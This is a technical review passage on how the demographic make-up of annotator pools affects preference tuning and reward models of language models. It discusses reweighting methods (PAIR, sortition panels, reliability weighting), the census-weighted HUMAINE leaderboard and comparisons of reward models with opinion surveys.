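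The effects of the annotators and the subject matter can also be hard to separate. *CARE* (2025) used DPO to tune models on native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers' ratings of responses to questions about culture. In one experiment with training sets of equal size, a Llama model trained only on questions about foreign cultures scored 4.69 out of 10 for Chinese culture and 2.98 for Arab culture. Including questions about the local culture raised these scores to 4.87 and 3.50. The annotators had the same background in both conditions, so the gains came from what the questions were about. A developer who hired annotators in a new country and let them write their own prompts would change both the annotators and the subject matter at once.

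*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) excludes model error by assuming a model that reproduces one group's ratings of arguments exactly, then compares those ratings with another group's. In one collection of arguments, experts' ratings followed the same general trend as crowdworkers', but predicting novices' ratings from another group's, or the reverse, gave effectively random results. A model that perfectly learns one group's judgments of argument quality can therefore still fail to predict another group's.

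Agreement between the groups was also always lower than agreement within the more consistent group. This is weak evidence that their views differ, because careful people will agree less with careless people than with one another, even if both groups have the same opinions on average.

Correction is harder when the pool lacks a group altogether. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) comes closest to testing this case. The researchers trained a Llama model to use people's demographics to predict how offensive they would find a text, and left several groups out of the training data, including Brazilians and everyone aged 50 or over. The model still made useful predictions for the missing groups, but its estimates were better calibrated for groups it had seen. A developer might use such a model to fill cells that have no annotators, but should expect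 larger errors there than in other cells.

### Random halves of one group

Before attributing a difference between models to their annotators' groups, researchers need to know how much two models would differ if their annotators came from the same group. They can measure this by randomly splitting one group in half, training a model on each half, and repeating the process with many different splits. If the gap between models trained on men's and women's annotations is no larger than the usual gap between models trained on two halves of the women, the experiment gives no good evidence that gender matters.

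The split has to be by person, because if one participant's ratings appear in both halves, the halves will be too similar and the comparison will understate the role of chance. Both halves should also cover a similar mix of topics. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, inconsistency varied more between topics than between people. A half with more of the topics that people rate inconsistently could therefore produce a noisier model even if its annotators were no less careful.

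The InstructGPT reward model test is close to a comparison of this kind, since all the annotators came from one screened pool. The reward models were 2.8 points less accurate on new annotators from that pool than on the annotators they were trained on. If OpenAI had tested them on a random sample of US adults and found a loss of three points, that alone would not have shown that the public's preferences differed from the annotators'.

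Orlikowski and colleagues used a related control in their 2023 study of toxicity ratings. They shuffled annotators among demographic groups but kept the groups' relative sizes, so the models with real and random groups had the same structure. The real groups improved predictions no more than the random ones did. Scores were also less stable for small groups. For the 23 non-binary annotators, the model with real groups scored 56.8 out of 100 and the one with random groups 58.0, but each score had a standard deviation of about seven points across repeated tests, compared with about half a point for men.

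Ali and colleagues did not compare models trained on different samples of White participants, but their data are large enough to do so. Their 748 White participants are enough for five separate samples of 138, the number of Black participants. Tuning all seven models on each sample would take 35 training runs and give ten gaps between pairs of White samples. If those gaps had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the reported 4.7 points between White and Black participants' models nearly a fifth of the time. If the standard deviation were one point, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

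Variation among the Black participants is harder to measure, because splitting them leaves only 69 people in each half. If chance differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, gaps between these halves would be about 1.4 times as large as gaps between two full samples, so researchers would need to divide them by 1.4 before comparing them with the 4.7. Researchers could measure the variation more directly by recruiting a second sample of 138 Black participants.

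## Training on a corrected annotator pool

A developer who corrects an annotator pool usually keeps most people's judgments and gives some groups more weight, rather than replacing one group's ratings with another's. Two research teams have tested such corrections in training. One simulated its annotators, so it knew what the whole population would have said, and the other used real participants from the PRISM dataset.

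### Copying the judgments of missing groups

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) corrects a dataset by copying judgments from groups with too few annotators. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. In the paper's example, six annotators of type A and three of type B judge each text, although the two types are equally common in the population.

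1. *Weights.* Dividing each type's share of the population by its share of the pool gives 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B.
2. *Rescaling.* Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the researcher can multiply them all by a constant. Here, multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.
3. *Rounding and copying.* The researcher rounds each weight to a whole number and includes each judgment that many times. Type A's judgments appear once and type B's appear twice, which makes 12 lines per text, six from each type.

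The constant matters more in other pools. In the earlier example with 800 annotators from group A and 200 from group B, the weights were 0.625 and 2.5. The correct ratio is one to four, but rounding the weights directly would give 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on how the software rounds halves. Multiplying by 1.6 first gives exactly 1 and 4. Without rescaling, any weight below 0.5 would round to zero, and that annotator's judgments would be dropped. A larger constant brings the rounded weights closer to the right ratio but makes the dataset longer and training slower.

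Including a judgment twice has the same effect on the total loss as doubling its weight, and it adds no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 lines in the example are equivalent to only eight independent judgments. In Anthropic's larger annotator group from 2022, each choice made by the two people aged 65 or over would have to appear about 16 times. A model trained on one person's choice that many times may memorize it instead of learning what older people tend to prefer.

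### What PAIR recovered in a simulation

Eckman and colleagues used 3,000 tweets, each with 15 real judgments of whether it contained offensive language and 15 of whether it contained hate speech. For each tweet, they randomly kept 12 judgments of each kind and calculated p, the share that were yes. They then invented a population in which half the people, type A, say yes with probability p − d and the other half, type B, say yes with probability p + d, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They tried six values of the offset d, from 0.05 to 0.30.

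Suppose half of the original annotators called a tweet offensive, and d is 0.2. Type A then calls it offensive 30% of the time and type B 70%. The table shows the expected share of "offensive" judgments in each of the four datasets the researchers built.

| Dataset | Type A judgments | Type B judgments | Expected share "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, 9 judgments | 6 | 3 | 43% |
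| Unbalanced, 12 judgments | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Corrected by PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The unbalanced dataset with 12 judgments is a useful control because it has as many judgments as the representative dataset and differs only in who made them.

On each dataset, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small 2019 language model common in text classification. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing, and averaged the results of five training runs. They measured calibration error as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of annotators who said yes. They also calculated F1, a score for yes-or-no predictions that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

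For offensive language, PAIR brought calibration error close to that of models trained on representative data at every value of d. Models trained on unbalanced data had higher calibration error, which grew with d. F1 hardly differed between the four datasets, although it fell for all of them as d increased.

F1 did not reveal the problem because it changes only when a prediction switches between yes and no. When d is 0.2, the pool of six and three lowers each tweet's expected share of "offensive" labels by about seven percentage points. This reverses the majority only for tweets that 50–57% of the population would call offensive. Accuracy has the same limitation in reward models. Raj's correction for rating habits reduced the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% on average without changing accuracy.

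For hate speech, PAIR did not clearly improve calibration or F1, and for d between 0.10 and 0.20 even the unbalanced datasets gave lower calibration error than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues attribute these results to the design of the simulation and the rarity of hate speech, which was found in only 16.7% of judgments.

The design may explain most of this result. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and d is 0.2, type A's probability stays at zero because it cannot go lower, but type B's rises to 20%. The simulated population's labels are then 10% yes, and those from the unbalanced pool of six and three are 6.7% yes. The paper's definition of calibration error still treats 0% as the correct answer for this tweet, so it would penalize a model for accurately learning the simulated population's view.

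The researchers also repeated the analysis on tweets where 40–60% of the original annotators had said yes, which keeps all the probabilities away from 0 and 1. PAIR improved calibration on these tweets for both offensive language and hate speech. But only 267 and 360 tweets met this condition. The researchers also generated each dataset only once per value of d, so their five training runs don't show how much the results would change with another set of simulated judgments.

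The bigger limitation is that Eckman and colleagues introduced the bias through the same variable they used to correct it. Apart from chance, the simulated annotators differ only by type, and the researchers know everyone's type. Selection is therefore ignorable by design, and post-stratification must recover the right shares on average. The experiment tests whether a trained classifier's predictions then follow the corrected shares. They did for offensive language, where 12 lines of data on each tweet forced the predictions to fall between conflicting judgments.

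In practice, developers don't know which annotators are type A or B. Suppose a developer records only gender, and 60% of type B people are women, compared with 40% of type A people. Weighting the pool of six type A and three type B annotators until it is half women would raise type B's share only from 33% to 34%, instead of to 50%. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used are related to the judgments, and that annotators sometimes give false information about themselves. They recommend using social science research to choose the characteristics before collecting the data.

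### A lottery for annotators

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (ICML 2026) bases its correction on sortition, the procedure used to select citizens' assemblies. These assemblies are groups of ordinary people who meet to advise on public policy. Their organizers collect volunteers, set quotas for characteristics such as age and gender, and choose a panel by lottery from those that meet every quota.

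The lottery gives each volunteer an inclusion probability, which is the chance of being selected for the panel. Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, but some leave certain volunteers with almost no chance of selection. The researchers used LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

With a single characteristic, inclusion probabilities are post-stratification weights on a different scale. Suppose a panel of 100 must have 50 people from each group, and the pool has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. Each person's chance of selection is then 6.25% in group A and 25% in group B, the same one-to-four ratio as the post-stratification weights.

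Quotas on several characteristics resemble raking, in that a panel can have the right numbers of women and retired people but too few retired women. When a group is so scarce in the pool that its members would need extreme weights, quotas limit the size of the panel instead. If the pool has only two people aged 65 or over and they must make up 22% of the panel, the panel can have at most nine members.

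An earlier version of the sortition paper gives the details of the experiment. The researchers set quotas for seven characteristics to resemble US adults, with some leeway around each target, and drew one panel of 145 PRISM participants. It met every quota, and the largest deviation from a target was 4.4 percentage points. They then used DPO to tune Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four versions of the data:

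- *Full PRISM* uses all 57,750 pairs from 1,394 annotators, without weights.
- *US-Rep* uses 9,541 pairs from 230 annotators in the sample that PRISM's creators had designed to represent the US.
- *Hard Panel* uses only the 5,737 pairs from the 145 panel members.
- *Soft Panel* uses all 1,394 annotators but weights each by their inclusion probability.

### Why the Soft loss is the average Hard loss

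Let L_i be the average loss on annotator i's own pairs, and let π_i be that annotator's inclusion probability. For one panel of k people, the Hard loss is the sum of the members' L_i divided by k. Over many draws of the lottery, annotator i is on the panel a fraction π_i of the time, so the average is:

average Hard loss = (π_1 × L_1 + π_2 × L_2 + … ) / k

Every panel has k members, so the inclusion probabilities add up to k. The right-hand side is therefore an average of everyone's loss, weighted by inclusion probability, and the researchers define the Soft loss as this average.

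For example, suppose a pool has one person from group A and two from group B, and a panel needs one from each. The panel always includes the person from group A, and each person from group B has a one-half chance of being chosen. If the person from group A has a loss of 0.6 and the two from group B have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, the two possible panels have losses of 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.6. The Soft loss is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 2, which is also 0.6.

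The equality holds for any one model, but training on a panel and training on the weighted pool produce different models. A model trained on one panel fits that panel's members, including their personal quirks, while the Soft model must fit everyone in the pool at once.

### The results

The researchers judged the models against a public constitution, a list of 75 principles for AI behavior that Saffron Huang and others published in 2024. About 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed and voted on the principles. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, shuffling the answers each time.

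The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model won against the other four. Every training run had the same number of updates, so the number of passes is estimated from the size of each dataset.

| Training data | Annotators | Pairs | Passes through the data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
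| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| No tuning | – | – | – | 37.2% |

The Soft model beat the Full model in 52.0% of head-to-head comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard model beat the Full model in 61.8% and the US-Rep model in 57.6%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, and the Soft model's lead over the Full model was twice as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion.

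### Why the smallest dataset did best

The Soft model's gain in win rate over the Full model was about a seventh of the Hard model's, even though the Soft and Hard schemes share a demographic mix. If representativeness were all that mattered, the Soft model should have done about as well as a typical Hard model, so most of the Hard model's lead must come from something else.

One possible explanation is chance in which annotators were selected. If all the members of a random panel of 145 judged a pair of responses on which the population was evenly divided, chance alone would typically move the result by about four percentage points. Another panel selected the same way might have produced a worse model. The reported confidence intervals account for variation in the questions and rankings, but not in the choice of annotators. Training on ten different panels would show how much that choice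 matters.

Repetition may also explain the result. Every run had 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset, so the researchers sampled repeatedly from the smaller datasets. Among the tuned models, those trained with more passes over a smaller dataset always had higher win rates. The untuned model had the lowest win rate, so training more intensively on almost any of these pairs might have helped. To separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of repetition, researchers could train a model in the same way on data from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. The earlier version of the paper reports no such control.

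The researchers checked whether the models trained on small datasets had simply changed more. The Hard model's parameters had moved about 15% further from the starting model than the Full model's. When the researchers shortened the Hard model's training to 2,200 updates so that the distances matched, the order of the models stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly. The US-Rep model had also moved further than the Hard model but ranked lower, so the size of the change is not a good explanation. But even the shortened run went through the panel's pairs about 12 times, so the check doesn't rule out an effect of repetition.

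The Hard and Soft schemes also differ from Full PRISM in how they weight annotators. Both average each person's loss before combining people, so each annotator has equal weight before demographic weighting. Full PRISM counts every pair equally, so the most active annotators have the most influence. This difference, rather than the demographic weights, could explain some or all of the Soft model's two-point advantage over Full PRISM. Training a version of Full PRISM with equal weight per annotator would show how much it explains. Equal weighting can't explain why the Hard model beat the Soft model, since both used it.

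The result is more puzzling because only 56 of the 145 panel members were recruited in the US, and 27 in the UK. The researchers set no quota for country because they wanted a larger pool from which to fill the other quotas. The panel was 61% non-American, but the model trained on it fitted an American constitution better than the model trained on PRISM's own US sample did.

The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN helped by giving people with rare combinations of characteristics a real chance of selection, and by treating people with the same characteristics equally, which reduces the influence of individual quirks. That might explain the Hard model's lead over US-Rep, but not its lead over the Soft model, whose weights come from the same lottery. If anything, individual quirks should affect the Soft model less, because it averages across ten times as many people.

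It is also unclear how much the evaluation measured values. All the models started from base versions of Llama, which are not trained to hold a conversation, so some of the tuned models may simply have written clearer answers. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers fairly consistently and had only a mild preference for longer ones, but it could still have rewarded fluency. The researchers could ask it to rank the same answers for general quality, without showing it the principle. If the Hard model won by as much, its advantage would probably have little to do with the American public's values. A more direct test would be to ask a new random sample of US adults which model's answers they prefer.

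The ICML version adds a second preference dataset and tests different weighting functions and panel sizes. It calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gave the strongest result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much better data. The Hard model's large lead is therefore not a general advantage of representative panels. Comparing the Soft and Full models gives a better idea of what reweighting an existing dataset does, because both used the same people, pairs and number of passes. Reweighting had only a small effect on PRISM.

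### Weighting annotators by reliability

Other researchers also weight annotators in preference training, but mostly to reduce the influence of mistakes. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator gives it with some probability, called the annotator's reliability. The method alternates between two steps. It first uses the model's current prediction and the annotator's reliability to estimate the probability that each label is correct. It then trains the model with these probabilities as weights and sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels.

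If an annotator has reliability η, and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of p, the chance that the label is correct is:

w = p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)]

The loss gives weight w to the annotator's choice and 1 − w to the opposite choice. This weighting improved four tuning methods, including DPO, by up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instruction-following.

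The method could do the opposite of what a population correction should do. Suppose 80% of the pool (group A) always prefers response 1 on a certain type of pair, and the other 20% (group B) always prefers response 2. A model trained on all the choices predicts response 1 with probability 0.8. If everyone starts with a reliability of 0.8, group B's labels get a w of 0.5, so its reliability falls to 0.5. If the model's prediction stays the same, w falls to 0.2 in the next round, and training then counts group B's choices mostly as votes for response 1. In a real dataset, the groups would also agree on many pairs, which would keep group B's reliability higher, but a consistent minority would still look less reliable than the majority.

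Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. When the method's scaling constant is 1, a pair that splits five equally reliable annotators three to two gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. Huang and colleagues describe the inferred preference as a statistical summary, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. But the method reduces the influence of disputed pairs, where the make-up of the pool is most likely to matter.

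Ghafouri and colleagues found that a person's inconsistency depends on the topic, so a single reliability score per annotator may also be too crude. A developer who wants both careful and representative data could estimate reliability from how consistently each person answers repeated questions, rather than from how often they agree with others, and use population weights to account for differences between people.

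*BA-DPO* (2026) adds terms to the DPO loss for specific biases, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, and leaves the weights unchanged. It estimates each bias either as one value for the whole pool or as a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. In its tests, ordinary DPO learned the bias every time, and the new loss removed most of it. A developer first has to decide whether the preference is a bias. If the public also prefers longer answers, the correction should bring the preference to the public's level rather than remove it.

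### Corrections outside the training loss

A developer can also estimate the target population's preferences and train on the estimates. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a method for evaluating finished models, but it could also produce these estimates. They ask a language model to rate responses as a person with certain characteristics would, and use its ratings to help predict human ratings. They average the predictions over the target population, then correct the average using the predictions' weighted errors on real annotators' ratings.

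Suppose the population is half group A and half group B, and the model predicts that 85% of A and 40% of B prefer response 1, for an average of 62.5%. Among the annotators, the actual figures are 90% and 30%, so the predictions are 5 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B. Weighted to the population, the corrections average −2.5 points, which brings the estimate to 60%. The method is called doubly robust because it gives a valid estimate if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. If the predictions are accurate, there is almost no error to weight, and if they are poor, accurate weights remove their bias.

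In partly simulated tests on PRISM and DICES, the method's confidence intervals stayed valid under stronger sampling bias than existing methods' intervals did. But the method assumes that selection is ignorable, so an unmeasured trait such as enthusiasm for technology can make both the predictions and the weights wrong.

Developers can also wait until after training to choose which population to represent. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) builds compact reward models of individual people from a small set of shared components and uses them as a jury, aiming to keep up with changing values without repeating large-scale data collection. A developer could in principle select jurors to match one population and later select others to match a different one. However, the jury could include only people whose preferences the developer had recorded or could predict.

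### Testing a broader sampling frame

Neither of the two main experiments recruited people from outside the original sampling frame. Eckman and colleagues invented the missing judgments, and the sortition panel consisted of people who had already joined Prolific. The experiments therefore show how changing the mix of available annotators affects training, but not how adding a new kind of annotator would.

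Neither PAIR nor the sortition study measured changes in a reward model's scores. PAIR trained classifiers of single texts, and the sortition study compared finished language models. But models tuned with DPO have implied reward scores, so comparing the Full and Soft models' scores on the same pairs would show which preferences the weights had changed, and by how much, without new training or an AI judge.

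A developer could test a correction by asking its usual annotators and a random sample of adults, recruited by mail, to judge the same pairs. It would train one reward model on the usual annotators' judgments, a second on the same judgments with weights, and a third on the random sample's judgments. If the correction works, the weighted model's scores should be closer to the third model's than the unweighted model's are. Comparing models trained on random halves of the mail sample would show how large a gap to expect from chance.

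Both groups would need to see the same responses, as well as the same prompts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people disagree, DPO's ranking of two responses can depend on how often other responses appear in the comparisons. In one example, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. If the two groups saw different responses, a difference between the models might come from the responses rather than the annotators.

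The developer should also report results for each group. If a weighted model moves closer to the random sample overall but further from people without a degree, the average alone would make the correction look successful. *MixDPO* (2026) measured how strongly a small Llama model, tuned with DPO, favored the responses that people had chosen. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the model tended to favor them less for education groups with few annotators, a difference hidden by the overall average. Such groups may simply be harder to predict, so a weak result for them doesn't prove that too few of their members took part.

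## Measuring existing models against population targets

Developers can also check how well a finished model suits a population without training anything new. They can ask a varied sample of people to compare models and weight the results to match a census, or they can compare a reward model's scores with answers to opinion surveys. These methods can reveal a mismatch with the population, but finding its cause takes further work.

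### A census-weighted leaderboard

HUMAINE is a leaderboard run by Prolific, the recruitment website that also supplied PRISM's participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 Prolific participants in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model or called a tie, both overall and on four qualities such as communication style. The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, so that each of 22 groups, such as US Republicans or Britons aged 55 and over, supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

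There may be fewer than 23,404 different people, since participants could take part more than once. An earlier version of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reported 21,352 participants, but *HUMAINE* (2025), an article that launched the leaderboard, gave that figure for completed comparisons.

To rank the models, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. Each model i has a base skill θ_i, plus an adjustment for the participant's age group, another for their ethnic group and a third for their politics. If Δu_i is the sum of the three adjustments, model i's advantage over model j is:

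η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (Δu_i − Δu_j) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. A further parameter, ν, allows for ties:

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. Among participants who pick a winner, the odds in favor of model i are e^(2η), so an η of 0.5 equals a one-point lead in ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.

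With 28 models, each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so a model's raw win rate within a group would have a standard error of about four percentage points. To reduce this noise, Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling, as in MRP. They estimated a single scale, τ, for all the age adjustments and used separate scales for ethnicity and politics. If age groups rank the models alike, τ is close to zero and the age adjustments almost vanish. The prior on τ also favors small differences. Its mean is 1/12, at which a typical adjustment would raise a model's share of decisive choices against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%.

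In the last step, the researchers average a model's adjustments for each characteristic, weighting each group by its share of the census population. They add these averages, divided by √3, to the model's base skill. The model's final score is its expected total points from one contest against each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among US participants aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

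Changes in rank can make small differences in preference look large. If neighboring models differ in skill by 0.02, a model can climb three places by raising its share of decisive choices against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's main Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models showed the opposite pattern. Prolific notes that neighbors in the middle of the table are nearly tied, so a slight difference in preferences between the countries is enough to reorder them.

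Individual choices remained hard to predict. Prolific's best predictions of which model a person would choose were right about 66% of the time, and adding the person's profile and past judgments hardly helped. Prolific also reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure covers things like which qualities drive a person's decision and how much they write in comments, not which model they choose.

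### How much the weights change the ranking

Petrova and colleagues publish neither the weights nor an unweighted ranking, so readers cannot tell how much the correction changed the ranking. *HUMAINE* comes closest to addressing this when it says that differences between groups were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings".

The formula suggests that the age weights have little effect, even though age groups disagree the most. The adjustments for each characteristic average to zero when all groups count equally, so the weights matter only as far as the groups differ in size. The US adult age groups are close to a third each: about 30% are 18 to 34, 32% are 35 to 54, and 38% are 55 or over. Suppose a model's age adjustments are 0.3 for the youngest group, zero for the middle group and −0.3 for the oldest. Against an equal opponent, it would win 59% of decisive choices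 among the youngest and 41% among the oldest. The census weights would lower its overall share from 50% to 49.3%.

Ethnicity could matter more, because the groups differ so much in size. Suppose a model has an adjustment of 0.3 among white Americans and −0.1 in each of the other three US groups. If white people are 60% of the population, the weights raise the model's share from 50% to 54%.

These examples compare the census weights with equal weights for every group, not with a ranking that counts every vote equally. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused HUMAINE votes on 15 models and lists 14,266 from the largest of four ethnic groups and 1,392 from the smallest. The largest group, presumably white participants, cast about 62% of the four groups' votes, which is close to its share of US adults. Census weights might therefore change a ranking based on raw votes very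 little. Prolific has released each participant's choices, age, ethnicity, politics and country, so other researchers could calculate how much census weights change the ranking from either baseline.

### Assumptions behind the weights

HUMAINE's model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences by the same amount as a Republican's. Petrova and colleagues checked for interactions only in how often people called a tie. Interactions explained 7% of the variance in tie rates across combinations of age and politics in the US, and 50% across combinations of politics and ethnicity in the UK.

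The higher figure may be largely noise. Only 26 UK observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, and a tie rate calculated from so few has a standard error of about six percentage points. The largest interaction in the UK data was 8.5 points. More importantly, tie rates measure only how often people cannot choose, so older Democrats and older Republicans could call ties equally often and still favor different models.

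The weights also leave out education and sex. If Prolific's members are more educated than other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and educated people prefer different models, the weighted ranking will still be wrong. The weights do include politics, but the US census doesn't record it, so the population figures for politics must come from a source the paper doesn't name.

HUMAINE also assumes that it can average skill scores instead of probabilities, which is less of a problem. The two methods can give different answers when groups disagree strongly, but the disagreements here are probably too small to matter much. If 75% of one half of the population and 55% of the other half prefer a model, the true average is 65%, and averaging the scores gives 65.7%. Averaging scores is also more practical because the adjustments add up, so the researchers need only the population totals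 for each characteristic, not the share of every combination.

As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so the age gap may partly reflect what people talked about. Health made up 12.9% of conversations, sports 8.8% and technology 8.1%. Ranking the models within each topic would help test this.

Every participant came from Prolific, which employs all three authors. The company sells access to its participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. The leaderboard covers only people who joined the site, and the census weights cannot correct for any unmeasured differences between them and the rest of the population.

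### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

HUMAINE measures what people think of finished language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) examined reward models by comparing their scores with people's opinions. It covered seven openly available models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard test, including Beaver from Peking University, Starling from Berkeley, and three from the OpenAssistant project.

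Most of the comparisons between groups used OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang also used PRISM. For each survey question, Yang had the reward model score every possible answer separately, giving it the question and the full list of answers each time. Dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials turns the scores into percentages, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

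Yang then compared these percentages with the shares of people who gave each answer. For answers with a natural order, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", the measure was:

agreement = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that people's answers would have to move to match the reward model's percentages. If a group splits 20%, 40% and 40% in the example above, the distance is 0.78 steps out of a possible two, so agreement is 0.61. For PRISM, where the answers have no order, Yang used the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of the difference between two sets of percentages.

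Agreement depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. Agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two OpenAssistant models built on Pythia. But on OpinionQA the reward models tended to rank the groups similarly. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 among income groups, and only 0.30 among ethnic groups.

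The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes were among the worst matched.

This order may partly reflect how divided each group is. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has no leaning. On a question with three ordered answers, its agreement would be 0.97 with a group that splits 30%, 40% and 30%, but 0.63 with a group that splits 80%, 15% and 5%. People at each political extreme probably agree with one another on many survey questions, so even a reward model with no political leaning could match them poorly. Yang does not report results for such a baseline.

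The level of agreement also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving the three scores in the earlier example would raise agreement from 0.61 to 0.74 without changing which answer scores highest. Yang puts more weight on the order of the groups, arguing that tuning depends on how a reward model ranks responses. But tuning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

A more basic difficulty is that people may not want a chatbot to share their opinions. Someone who strongly opposes abortion might still prefer a balanced answer about it. A reward model that perfectly learned that person's choices would score the balanced answer highly, so it could seem to match their survey answers poorly.

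Yang also tested whether a reward model would match a group better if the prompt named that group. One version described the person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a question about the characteristic followed by the person's reply. The effect sizes were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most of the reward models matched the groups better without these additions. Telling an existing reward model whose preferences to predict is therefore unlikely to be a good way to fill empty cells.

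### Why a mismatch cannot be traced to the annotators

If a reward model matches older Americans' preferences poorly, the cause may be that few of its annotators were old, but it could also be the base model, the prompts or the training method.

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained with identical preference data and settings on different base models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The reward models still differed systematically in the values they favored. The annotators were the same, so they could not have caused the difference.

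*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models ranked text written by their own base model, or by a relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also ranked Tulu models' responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

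Annotator demographics do not easily explain Yang's results. People with degrees were heavily overrepresented in the commercial annotator pools of 2022, yet Yang's reward models best matched people with less education. The seven models were also trained on very different sources. Starling's training data, for example, came from GPT-4's choices rather than human annotators. If the models still match similar groups, the cause is more likely something they share, such as similar text in their base models' training data or the way Yang measured agreement.

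The prompts matter because a reward model may have been trained on few comparisons about politics or religion. Its scores on survey questions would then depend on how it generalizes from other subjects and on what its base model had already learned. Survey answers such as "a somewhat good thing" are also much shorter than normal chatbot responses. Yang varied the format of one question and found that the order of the scores stayed much the same, but this does not show that the scores would predict people's choices between full responses.

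Developers can also change what a reward model learns from the same people. They might ask annotators to follow a rubric instead of their own opinions, keep only the majority's choice, or discard pairs on which people disagree. Any of these could weaken a minority's influence even in a representative pool.

To isolate the annotators' effect, a developer would need to change only the annotators, keeping the prompts, responses, instructions and training method the same. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would show how the annotators' effect compares with the base model's. Suppose a representative pool of annotators raises agreement with older people's choices from 70% to 72% with the first base model, and from 74% to 76% with the second. Changing the annotators then adds two points, while changing the base model adds four. A developer who saw only the first model's 70% might blame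 its annotators for all of its disagreement with older people.

### From a ranking to a reward model's scores

If two groups reliably rank language models differently, they must either sometimes prefer different responses or have asked about different things. Comparing their rankings can therefore show a developer where to look for differences in preference. However, a ranking averages over many conversations, while a reward model has to score individual responses.

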